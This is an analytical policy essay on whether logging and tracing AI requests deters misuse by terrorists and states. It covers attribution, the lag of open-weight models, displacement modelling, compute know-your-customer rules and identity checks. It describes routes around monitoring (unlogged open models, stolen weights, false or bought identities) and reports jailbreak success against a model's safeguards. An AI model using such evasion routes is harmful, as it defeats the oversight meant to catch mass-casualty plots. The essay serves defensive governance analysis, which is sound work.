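Publicising monitoring can therefore stop more plots or fewer. Suppose 100 plotters use a service, and secret monitoring would catch 40 of them. If the provider publicises the monitoring, some plotters give up, some carry on without the service, and the rest are more careful, so the monitoring catches only 10. Publicity then stops more plots only if more than 30 plotters give up. The threshold would be somewhat lower in practice, because some of those who carried on without AI would fail for lack of help.

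Whether publicizing traceability is better than detecting plotters quietly depends on how committed they are. Publicity may persuade many to stop if most are wavering, but if most are committed, they will mainly learn to hide, and quiet detection is worth more. The people most capable of catastrophic misuse may well be committed, but their suppliers and financiers may not be.

A commercial provider can't keep its logging entirely secret, because customers need to know what it stores about them. But it can keep its detection methods secret, as Anthropic did with the signal that exposed the Chinese spying campaign. Would-be attackers then know that they are being monitored but not what to avoid. Published retention periods are more useful to attackers, because they can plan a slow plot around them.

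A policy page is also unlikely to frighten many people, because few read one, and Preibusch found that even worldwide news coverage held the public's interest only briefly. News of arrests that began with a provider's warning would probably do more to make the risk feel real. The Tumbler Ridge case may have made the risk seem smaller, because OpenAI banned the attacker without telling the police.

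## Does the risk of being traced restrain hostile states?

A state has territory, armed forces and trade that its victims can strike or cut off, so it usually has much more to lose than a terrorist who expects to die. Fear of being traced probably helps keep states from the worst attacks. It has done much less to restrain state hackers, because victims often identify their attackers and then do little about it. A state can also avoid AI logs more easily than most terrorists can, by running a capable model on its own computers.

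### Why states are easier to deter but harder to punish

In the previous section's example, an attacker with an expected gain (sV) of 20 who stood to lose 50 (C) backed out only once the chance of identification (p) passed 40%. If the attacker is a government that would lose 1,000 because its victim would go to war, a 2% chance of identification cancels out the gain.

The victim also has to act on what it learns. If r is the chance that it retaliates after identifying the attacker, the government goes ahead if

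sV − prC > 0.

If investigators have a 90% chance of identifying the government but the victim retaliates in only one case in 50, prC is 0.9 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 18, and the attack is still worthwhile. A country that would go to war over thousands of deaths may do almost nothing about stolen emails, so equally good tracing can deter a massacre but not espionage.

Proxies can reduce both p and r. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) describes state involvement ranging from assigning hackers a specific mission to loosely steering or approving of a criminal group. The hackers may be working out of patriotism, for money or to stay out of prison, so even identifying them may not show that a government gave the order. Governments can also shelter the people investigators name.

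A state can avoid leaving records with an AI provider by building its own model, running an open-weight one, or using false accounts to copy the abilities of a closed one.

### How investigators identify a state

Investigators can rarely identify who carried out a cyber attack from a single clue. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty on three levels. Technical staff use malware, server addresses and traces of network activity to establish how the intruders got in. Analysts combine this with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what kind of group could have run it. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow at each level, because malicious code rarely reveals a motive.

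Other sources can add a lot to digital traces when investigators are trying to identify an attacker. In 1998 American officials discovered Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other institutions. Investigators started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human informants. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. This combined evidence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

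Private researchers can sometimes trace hackers too. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike followed a hacker's online nickname to registration records, then to a real name and a photo album. Pictures in a folder called "office" led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. But Rid and Buchanan think only states can gather enough evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

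Investigators often look at the hours when hackers work and the language settings on their machines, but these clues are weak on their own because a careful attacker can fake them. Mistakes, such as connecting once without hiding an internet address, tend to be stronger evidence. Attribution is therefore harder when the attacker is skilled, and also when investigators have little time or expertise.

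*Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes narrowing the list of suspects before examining the attack, by asking which states have the capacity and incentive to delegate attacks to independent hackers. This could prevent some false accusations, but it could also help an attacker frame a state on that list.

### What an AI log would add

When attackers rent a server, its owner may have registration details and logs, which Rid and Buchanan treat as useful leads. An AI provider's log may offer similar leads, but it may also contain the attackers' instructions in plain language, including the names of targets and the reasons for choosing them. For instance, the Russian influence operators who had ChatGPT write their internal reports disclosed the name of their own fake think tank.

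AI logs may matter more as other clues disappear. In the past, investigators identified many attackers largely from human traces, such as how they designed attack code or reused old malware, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). If a model writes new code for each attack, those traces may no longer show. But the provider may still have the code and a record of which account asked for it, if investigators request them before the retention period ends.

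Logs could also help governments make their case in public. Experts doubted the FBI's claim that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures in 2014 until more evidence came out (Edwards 2017). Hinck and Maurer note that courts often cannot admit intelligence about hacking, and that publishing it may expose the people or methods that produced it. A chat record that prosecutors obtained from a company would usually carry less of this risk.

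Edwards also points out that people can copy, alter or invent digital records. This can make a log much weaker evidence. Suppose investigators have two suspects and think country A is three times as likely to be responsible as country B, which gives A a 75% chance. They then find an account whose language and working hours fit A. If A's hackers would leave such a trail 80% of the time and B's only 10% of the time, the odds rise from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1, or 96%. But if B is good at framing A and would leave the same trail 60% of the time, the odds rise only to 4 to 1, or 80%.

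More clues from the same account may not help, because an impostor can fake the language, the working hours and the boastful remarks together. Independent evidence, such as an intercepted phone call, is more useful.

If the account was stolen, investigators can still use the prompts and the connection's IP address, but they first have to rule out the real customer.

### Would a state give terrorists a nuclear weapon?

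The strongest case that tracing deters states concerns nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a hostile government is very unlikely to secretly give terrorists a bomb, because it could not expect to stay anonymous. Many officials have feared that a government might do this and let the terrorists take the blame.

Giving a nuclear weapon to terrorists makes sense only as a way to avoid blame, because a leader who did not care about retaliation could launch it directly. But investigators usually identify the group behind a deadly attack. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary by the same two researchers, puts the rate at 73% for high-casualty terrorist attacks and 97% for attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

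Investigators would then have to identify the group's sponsor. Lieber and Press expect this to be easy, because few states sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one or two sponsors. A government would also entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and that relationship would implicate the government. In 2013, Lieber and Press counted only one sponsor of terrorism, Pakistan, that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The list of suspects has since grown slightly, because the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors in 2017.

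The argument would hold with a figure well below 97%. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, notes that researchers could name the attacker in only 40% to 45% of all attacks in a large terrorism database, and that the rate rises with the number of deaths. Even 40% is far above the 2% that was enough to deter the government in the example if the victim was nearly certain to retaliate, as it probably would be after a nuclear attack.

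The figures are limited because they come from conventional attacks and measure only how often investigators identify a group, which is the first half of the task. A short list of suspects could also lead an angry victim to blame the wrong state. If a government expects to be blamed whatever it does, the threat of retaliation gives it less reason to hold back.

Another difficulty, Leah writes, is that the material might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the renegade Pakistani nuclear scientist. Levi's analysis of how to deter state sponsors of nuclear terrorism also considers weapons that terrorists obtain through a security breach. Fear of being traced cannot deter a government from a transfer it never chose to make, though it might lead the government to guard its weapons better. Lieber and Press make a good case that deliberate transfers are unlikely, but their argument covers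 only some of the ways terrorists might get a bomb.

Lieber and Press's argument also gives little support to AI logging in particular, because a chat log would be one more source in an investigation that already had many. Investigators have mostly attributed terrorist attacks through phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. Lieber and Press think these sources matter more than nuclear forensics, which traces bomb material to the reactor or mine it came from.

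### Pathogens and cyber attacks

The argument is weaker for pathogens, mainly because the list of suspects is longer. A nuclear bomb needs material that few states have. A laboratory can grow a large amount of a pathogen from a small sample, or in some cases build a virus from its published genetic sequence. Investigators may also have to establish that an outbreak was deliberate, perhaps weeks after the release.

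A pathogen leaves physical evidence, which Edwards regards as harder to fake than digital records. But its genetic sequence may show which strain it is without showing who released it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Although the attack was obviously deliberate and took place in the United States, the FBI took nearly seven years to name the government scientist it held responsible.

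This does not necessarily make a biological attack look safe to a government. If the attack is worth 20, as before, and the loss from retaliation would be 1,000, a 30% chance of identification and a 50% chance of retaliation give an expected loss, prC, of 150. That is far more than 20, so the government is deterred. But a leader who believed that everyone would take the outbreak for a natural one might put the chance of identification at 1%. The expected loss would then be only 5, less than the attack is worth. A contagious pathogen could also spread to the attacker's own population, which is a reason for restraint even if nobody traces the attack.

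An AI log could help more here than in a nuclear case. If it showed that an account had designed the unusual sequence investigators found in patients, it would narrow a long list of suspects to a short one. But a state weapons programme has good reason to do that work on its own computers.

Investigators often identify the state behind a cyber attack, but a strong response may not follow. In 2017, malware called NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026). The United States imposed sanctions and in 2020 charged members of a Russian military unit. These are light penalties for a state that caused damage on this scale.

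The same paper rates the technical evidence as weakest for Volt Typhoon, a campaign that the US cybersecurity agency attributes to China. The hackers used tools already present in their victims' systems, so they left few distinctive traces. American officials still named China, which suggests that governments can attribute an attack despite weak technical evidence when they have other good sources.

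Attribution can also be slow. *Games States Play in Cyberspace*, a 2021 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates that about three years passed on average between the Russian unit's attacks and the charges. The attackers were hidden for less time than that, because experts had blamed Russia long before the charges, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The commentary suggests that the delay could tempt states into bolder operations, but it supports that suggestion with an analogy to children waiting for a second marshmallow, so I would give it little weight.

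### What exposure has done to state hackers

Public exposure can interrupt a hacking operation for months. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a detailed report on a Chinese military hacking unit. Rid and Buchanan report that the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after publication. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, dismantled it within an hour of a report by another security firm, Kaspersky. But the hackers behind the NetTraveler campaign moved their control servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

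Several other campaigns disappeared after Kaspersky described them. This is some evidence of deterrence, but the same hackers may have returned with new tools that nobody connected to the old ones.

Criminal charges have a mixed record of restraining hostile states. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing companies' secrets, and in 2015 China agreed to stop such theft. *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (Hinck and Maurer, 2019) reports that some analysts credit the charges with bringing about the agreement. The Cipher Brief also argues that the charges added to American pressure on China, but other forms of pressure may have mattered more. By late 2018 the agreement had broken down.

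From 2014 to early 2020, American prosecutors unsealed at least 24 cases against 93 foreigners whom they linked to state hacking or influence operations. Hinck and Maurer found that police had arrested only 6% of them, and judged the effect on states' behaviour unclear. According to TechTarget, CrowdStrike reported in 2019 that groups named in indictments showed no sign of slowing down. TechTarget also quotes an expert who says determined groups find ways around financial sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations thought charges brought in 2020 were unlikely to change Russia's conduct.

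The charges may affect individual hackers more than governments. Hinck and Maurer (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) suggest that the risk of arrest may discourage some people from working for certain states. An expert quoted by CSIS says the Russian government regularly warns its hackers not to travel abroad after an indictment. A young programmer who wants to work or study abroad might therefore turn down a job with an intelligence service, but the service can probably find someone else.

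Like the public cases of AI misuse, this evidence leaves out attacks that never happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists 30 campaigns, from 2012 to 2024, that the US government attributed to people acting for states, but it can't include any that governments called off.

The list also consists mostly of spying, theft and disruption, which victims rarely punish severely. Governments may be more careful about attacks that could start a war. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that states often pressure hackers in their own countries to avoid provoking other governments, and gives this as one reason highly damaging attacks have been rare. If that is right, fear of retaliation restrains states, but mainly from attacks much worse than those prosecutors have charged their hackers with.

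### When the state runs the model

AI logs help with attribution only if investigators can get them. Ansari's September 2026 ratings of twenty governance mechanisms separate two roles a state could play: a user, who sends requests to someone else's system, and an operator, who runs the model and controls its records.

| Adversary's capability | Rating of request tracing against users and operators | Mechanisms adequate against a user | Mechanisms adequate against an operator |
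|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Adequate | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | Partly adequate | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | Inadequate | 3 of 20 | None |

Ansari does not apply request tracing to the other two roles, developing a model and retraining it, because that work happens before anyone sends a request.

Against a state that operates its own model, Ansari rates 17 of the mechanisms inadequate and three partly adequate. One of the three uses protected hardware to prove which software is running. Another cryptographically signs an agent's actions so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. A state might defeat both by compromising the keys they rely on. The third limits how many requests a customer can send. Ansari rates it partly adequate because an operator may still need a commercial platform to work at large scale, but that reason does not apply to a state with enough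 computers of its own.

Three mechanisms are adequate against a highly capable state that is only a user. Two measure how much computing the user consumes, and the third signs an agent's actions. They can make a record more complete or harder to forge, but they don't show who is behind a false identity.

These ratings are Ansari's own judgements, and no one attacked the systems to test them. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one grade on the other two, but rated only whether the technology is ready to use. Request tracing was not among the seven, and nobody re-rated the adversary matrix. The evidence about providers comes from keyword searches of their documents, not a full reading of every one.

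The "inadequate" rating for state users is more debatable, because tracing can sometimes work against a state. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, although only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The finding about states that run their own models is firmer, because those states control their own logs.

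## How much misuse would move to AI systems that nobody logs?

A state that runs its own model controls the records, as does anyone with a capable open-weight model and the hardware to run it. If commercial services logged everything strictly, some attackers would move to such systems. In late 2026, that would mean using models roughly three to seven months behind the newest ones. This lag would hinder attacks that only the newest models can help with, but would make almost no difference to other attacks.

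### A model with no account and no log

Classifiers, account histories and human review all depend on a provider between the user and the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider, so nobody else can record their prompts or ban them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer can't recall copies of a model after release, so it loses these options permanently.

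In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation that tracks terrorist incidents involving AI, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It sent the models requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Overall, the models refused 57% of requests outright, and about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would return. Two of the open-weight models, whose safeguards other people had already removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

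Two models are a small sample, and the result may not carry over to the largest ones. A model that complies may also answer badly, since removing safeguards can make its answers worse. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. It also allowed only one question and one answer each time, so it probably overstates how well intact safeguards work, because a real user who met a refusal would try again.

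Open models, as released, were not always less safe than closed ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest in the pilot, alongside Claude. But its developer cannot stop people who have the model files from changing that behaviour.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 with weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's 13 simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

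A closed model can end up in private hands too, if someone steals its weights. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted the files online. A thief who took the weights of a current frontier model could run it at full ability without a log. A state that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so the theft would help that state far more than it would help terrorists.

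Attackers could also use a hosting company in a country that requires no records, but they would have to trust the host, which they could avoid by running a model at home. The owner of an AI service advertised as unlogged could be lying, or the service could be a police trap. In 2021 police forces revealed that Anom, an encrypted phone service popular with organised criminals, had been an FBI operation all along, and they arrested more than 800 people.

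### What an attacker gives up by switching

The most capable models are still closed. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

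The gap is probably narrower for an attacker in practice than these figures suggest. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability, but an ordinary customer would have to get past those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so neither set of results shows how the models would do against a well-guarded target.

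Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target program on any of 41 browser vulnerabilities, but newer open models overtook it within weeks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks on the same set in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 56. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Roughly four months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on this test.

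The gap was wider on longer tasks. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, although that was Irregular's best result for an open model. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED, describes a November test by the evaluation company Vals. In two simulated break-ins, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek met 73% of the objectives, and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder scenario, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

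Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on what they measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a general index of ability. On that index, as of 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed model, and the leading American open model was 177 days behind. For hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, likens GLM-5.3 to the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

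Open models may also do better on tests than in use. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open models, are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to copy the abilities of closed models. The article suggests their lag could reach nine months.

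Suppose that in January closed models become good enough to help with a certain attack, and in July open models do too. A plotter who needs that help before July has to use a service that may keep a log. After July the plotter can run an open model that nobody logs, even if closed models have improved further by then. Logging therefore protects against each new ability only for as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

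Six months helps defenders more against some attacks than others. Software companies can find and fix many flaws in that time, though users are often slow to install the fixes. The fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Six months is rarely enough to develop, test and stockpile a new vaccine against a pathogen.

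Most of the evidence on how far open models lag behind the frontier concerns hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, so the gap could be smaller or larger in biology.

Open models have not yet led to an obvious disaster. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. By the end of the month, after a wave of critical software flaws had been disclosed, Lambert (2026) was reconsidering his view of these risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Neither observation settles much, because a disclosed flaw is not an attack, and investigators would struggle to attribute an attack to a model that the attacker had run in private.

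### Who owns the computers

The best open models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A government or a large criminal organisation could buy that hardware, but a lone attacker would almost certainly have to use somebody else's, and the owner could keep a record of how it was used.

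Smaller models that fit on a single graphics card trail much further behind, but they improve too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models an individual could run on consumer hardware matched the frontier models of a year earlier or less. If that still holds, a poorly funded attacker who wants complete privacy must currently use a model about a year behind the frontier. On a good gaming computer, they could run something close to the mid-2025 models that gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

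An inference provider can log prompts and answers, but a cloud company that rents out bare chips can record much less. It normally knows who is paying, how many chips they have and for how long, but it doesn't see the prompts. Its records could help investigators confirm that a suspect had rented eight chips for three months, but not that the suspect had used them to ask about nerve agents.

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require computing providers to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do. Under their scheme, the government and industry would agree on a threshold of computing power, high enough to exclude ordinary customers, and update it as technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of any customer who exceeded it, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. A provider could cut off a dangerous customer's access to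 the chips at any time, which a company that had sold them outright could not do.

The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The department took comments until April but issued no final rule before the Biden administration left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks came from a separate order he had signed in 2021.

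Both plans were mainly concerned with training, and running a finished model takes far less computing power. The revoked order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A GB300 chip can perform very roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight of them would take

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or nearly 160 years, to reach it. An attacker could run Kimi K3 day and night without coming anywhere near the threshold.

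A threshold low enough to catch this attacker would also catch large numbers of universities, hospitals and small companies. Ansari notes that checks on training cover a few large customers who rent computers for long periods, whereas checks on use would have to cover enormous numbers of small, automated requests. Monitoring each request also intrudes on privacy much more than recording who trained a model. Ansari also cites the objections that efficient open models make cloud companies less of a bottleneck, and that controlling access to open models only moves the risk elsewhere unless governments also control the hardware.

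A narrower rule could apply only to inference providers and require them to check customers who want to run a powerful model with its safeguards removed. Far fewer people have a legitimate reason to do that than to rent eight chips. Attackers could instead rent chips and run the model themselves, but they would need more technical skill and would still leave a payment record in their name unless they used a false identity.

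Governments can regulate only some of the hosts. The United States recently tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and Asian data centres now have idle chips, Tom's Hardware reports. An operator with idle chips has a reason not to ask new customers many questions. The new US voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models also leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

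Stopping the release of powerful open models would keep more attackers on logged services, but it would also take those models away from defenders. The Next Web reports that the AI company Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach. Honest organisations, like attackers, find models they can run privately useful because no outside company sees what they do with them. A hospital, for example, can use one without sending patients' records to anybody.

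### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Terrorists have switched methods before when governments guarded against one. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied the effects in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled several kinds of attack together to see whether one rose as another fell.

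Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. When the United States later fortified its embassies, fewer attackers seized buildings and more assassinated people. Each measure reduced the attacks it targeted, but a study that counted only those attacks would have overstated the benefit.

The comparison with AI is probably too optimistic. A hijacker who turned to kidnapping had to plan a different crime, with different skills and a different chance of success, whereas someone who leaves ChatGPT for an open model can continue the same plot and ask the same questions. On the other hand, a kidnapper doesn't need an aircraft, but a plotter who switches to a weaker model may get stuck on a problem that a better one would have solved.

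Car theft is a closer parallel, because thieves could switch between near-identical targets. West Germany made steering locks compulsory on every car in the early 1960s, and car theft fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971. Thieves there stole fewer new cars and more old ones, and the total hardly fell at first. Strict logging on Mythos and Fable alone would resemble the British policy, since attackers could still use many slightly older models.

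Displacement is far from universal, though. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found signs of displacement in 26% of comparisons and signs that crime also fell beyond the guarded places in 27%. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the original reduction. Many offenders take an opportunity that is close at hand and give up when it disappears, but a person who has spent months planning a mass killing is less likely to give up.

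AI providers have already seen some requests move elsewhere. For example, the platform that resold Claude to life scientists began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

### Putting numbers on displacement

A simple formula shows which of these uncertainties matter most. Let the risk without logging be 1, and let c be the share of it that passes through systems that would then be logged. A share x of those attackers switch to an unlogged system, where their chance of success is k times what it was before. The others stay, and the authorities interrupt a share d of their plots. The remaining risk is

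(1 − c) + c[xk + (1 − x)(1 − d)].

The first term is the risk from misuse that never involved a logged system. The square brackets cover plotters who switch to unlogged systems and still succeed, and those who stay on logged systems and avoid interruption.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the following inputs are only illustrative. Suppose that c = 0.7, x = 0.5 and d = 0.5. If switchers are only 40% as successful as before (k = 0.4), the remaining risk is

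0.3 + 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.25) = 0.615,

a fall of 38.5%. If open models are nearly as good, with k = 0.9, the remaining risk is 0.79, and logging has reduced it by only 21%.

The fall in risk can also be written as

c[x(1 − k) + (1 − x)d].

Logging thus reduces risk in two ways, by pushing some attackers to worse tools and by exposing those who stay. Displacement harms defenders only if attackers who switch do better than those who stay, which happens when k is greater than 1 − d. If d = 0.5, for example, defenders gain from every attacker who switches as long as k is below 0.5.

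| Fall in risk, with c = 0.7 and d = 0.5 (illustrative) | Switchers' relative success k = 0.4 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% switch | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| 50% switch | 38.5% | 28% | 21% |
| 90% switch | 41% | 22% | 10% |

The quality of open models makes little difference when few attackers switch, but when nearly all of them do, logging removes two-fifths of the risk if open models are weak and a tenth if they are strong. The capability lag directly affects k, so as open models catch up, the benefit for any particular kind of attack moves from the left of the table towards the right.

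k could even be above 1. A closed model that refuses dangerous questions may be less use to an attacker than a weaker model that answers them. Well-informed attackers would already be using the weaker model, and so would not count towards c. But if strict logging pushed less informed ones to discover it, the risk could rise. With k = 1.3 and 80% of attackers switching, it rises by about 10%.

If inference and cloud providers kept records, c would rise and attackers would have fewer unlogged systems to switch to. Suppose c rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and the share of attackers who switch falls from 50% to 25%. With k = 0.9, risk would fall by 36% instead of 21%. This assumes that the authorities also interrupt half of the plots on the newly logged systems, which is unlikely where a cloud company sees only payments and chip-hours.

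A single value of x also ignores differences between attackers. Suppose 90% of capable groups switch to unlogged systems and remain nearly as effective (k = 0.9), while 20% of less capable attackers switch and do much worse (k = 0.4). With c and d as in the table, logging reduces the risk from capable groups by about 10% and the risk from the others by 36%. If capable groups account for nine-tenths of the danger of a mass-casualty attack, logging reduces the total danger by only about 12%.

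## Can each account be tied to a real person or institution?

Attackers who stay on a logged service can still hide behind a false name. Investigators might trace a log to "J. Smith", a prepaid card and a rented internet address without learning who used the account. OpenAI and Anthropic now check identities fairly thoroughly before they unlock their models' strongest hacking abilities, but they check ordinary accounts much less. The thorough checks should stop most lone attackers, but they are weaker against people who steal an identity, set up a front company or already work for an approved institution.

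False names also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, an attacker who feared prison backed out once the chance of identification passed 40%. Suppose investigators can use a log to find the right account half the time, but only half of those accounts are registered under the user's real name. The chance of identification is then about 25%, so the attacker goes ahead.

### What each check proves

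An email address proves only that someone can open an inbox. A phone number is a little harder to get anonymously. A payment card can be traced to a bank, which has probably checked its customer's identity, but the card may be stolen.

Checking an identity document ties an account more closely to a real person. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some uses of Claude require an original government photo ID, such as a passport, and sometimes a live selfie. This should stop most people who have only bought a scan of a stranger's passport, but not someone who pays the stranger to complete the check and hand over the account.

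A passport doesn't show its holder's occupation, so a provider that wants to confirm it has to ask an employer or university. Organisations that verify with Anthropic give a legal name, address and registration number, which show that the organisation exists but not that it does what it claims.

The last check is of the user's stated purpose. People can easily invent a reason for wanting a powerful tool, but reviewers can compare that reason with the log. For example, a user who claims to study plant genes will have trouble explaining months of questions about influenza.

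### Institutions that vouch for scientists

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 ways to prevent misuse of AI systems that help design proteins and other biological agents, and puts know-your-customer checks among the seven most promising. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) develops that idea into a detailed scheme. The host, the organisation that runs the tool, would ask whether it can trust the user, because nobody can reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous from its sequence alone.

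In the first of three tiers, researchers apply through their university, company or hospital, which confirms who they are and what they want to do. The host decides which institutions to trust, and applies stricter standards for riskier tools. It refuses anyone on government lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and restricted companies, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

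The second tier screens the tool's output. Software compares each design with known pathogens, and the host can freeze a suspicious one until somebody reviews it. The reviewer lets through a design resembling a viral protein if the user is a researcher working on a flu vaccine, but investigates further if the user claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes.

In the third tier, the host looks for patterns over time, such as repeated flags or work that drifts from the declared project. A person has to review the case before the host suspends anyone.

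Users who lie lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for such people can lose access for all its researchers. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share a list of banned users, so that someone banned from one tool can't sign up for another. The threat to institutions is probably less credible against large ones. A host would lose little by cutting off a small private laboratory, but it would hesitate to cut off a university with thousands of users over one graduate student.

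*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, proposes stricter checks on users of more dangerous tools. It is also stricter about downloading a tool than about using it on the host's servers, because the host can't monitor a tool once it has been downloaded.

| Risk level, with an example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
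|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: a general model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3: designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified members of the scientific community | Users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4: trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Identified scientists with a documented project | Identified members of the scientific community |

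The host might check affiliation by asking for an institutional email address or proof of membership in a relevant group. For a stricter check, it might hold a video call or inspect a government ID, and look for publications or conference talks. For the strictest check, it would read grant documents or telephone a colleague who knows the project.

The lightest of these checks would be easy to beat. Anyone who stole a student's university password could probably use a level 3 tool on the host's servers. Carter and Butchello note that even their strictest level requires less than companies selling DNA do when a customer orders something dangerous. Those companies often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

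Neither scheme can control tools that are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading biological AI tools in detail and found that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open-source. Many are also cheap to reproduce. Moulange and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training RoseTTAFold, a popular tool for predicting protein structures, would cost about $10,000. A skilled group turned away by a host could therefore build some tools itself.

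### Who gets the strongest hacking models

OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds specialised hacking models and normally accepts only organisations. OpenAI bans members from reselling access or passing it on to customers.

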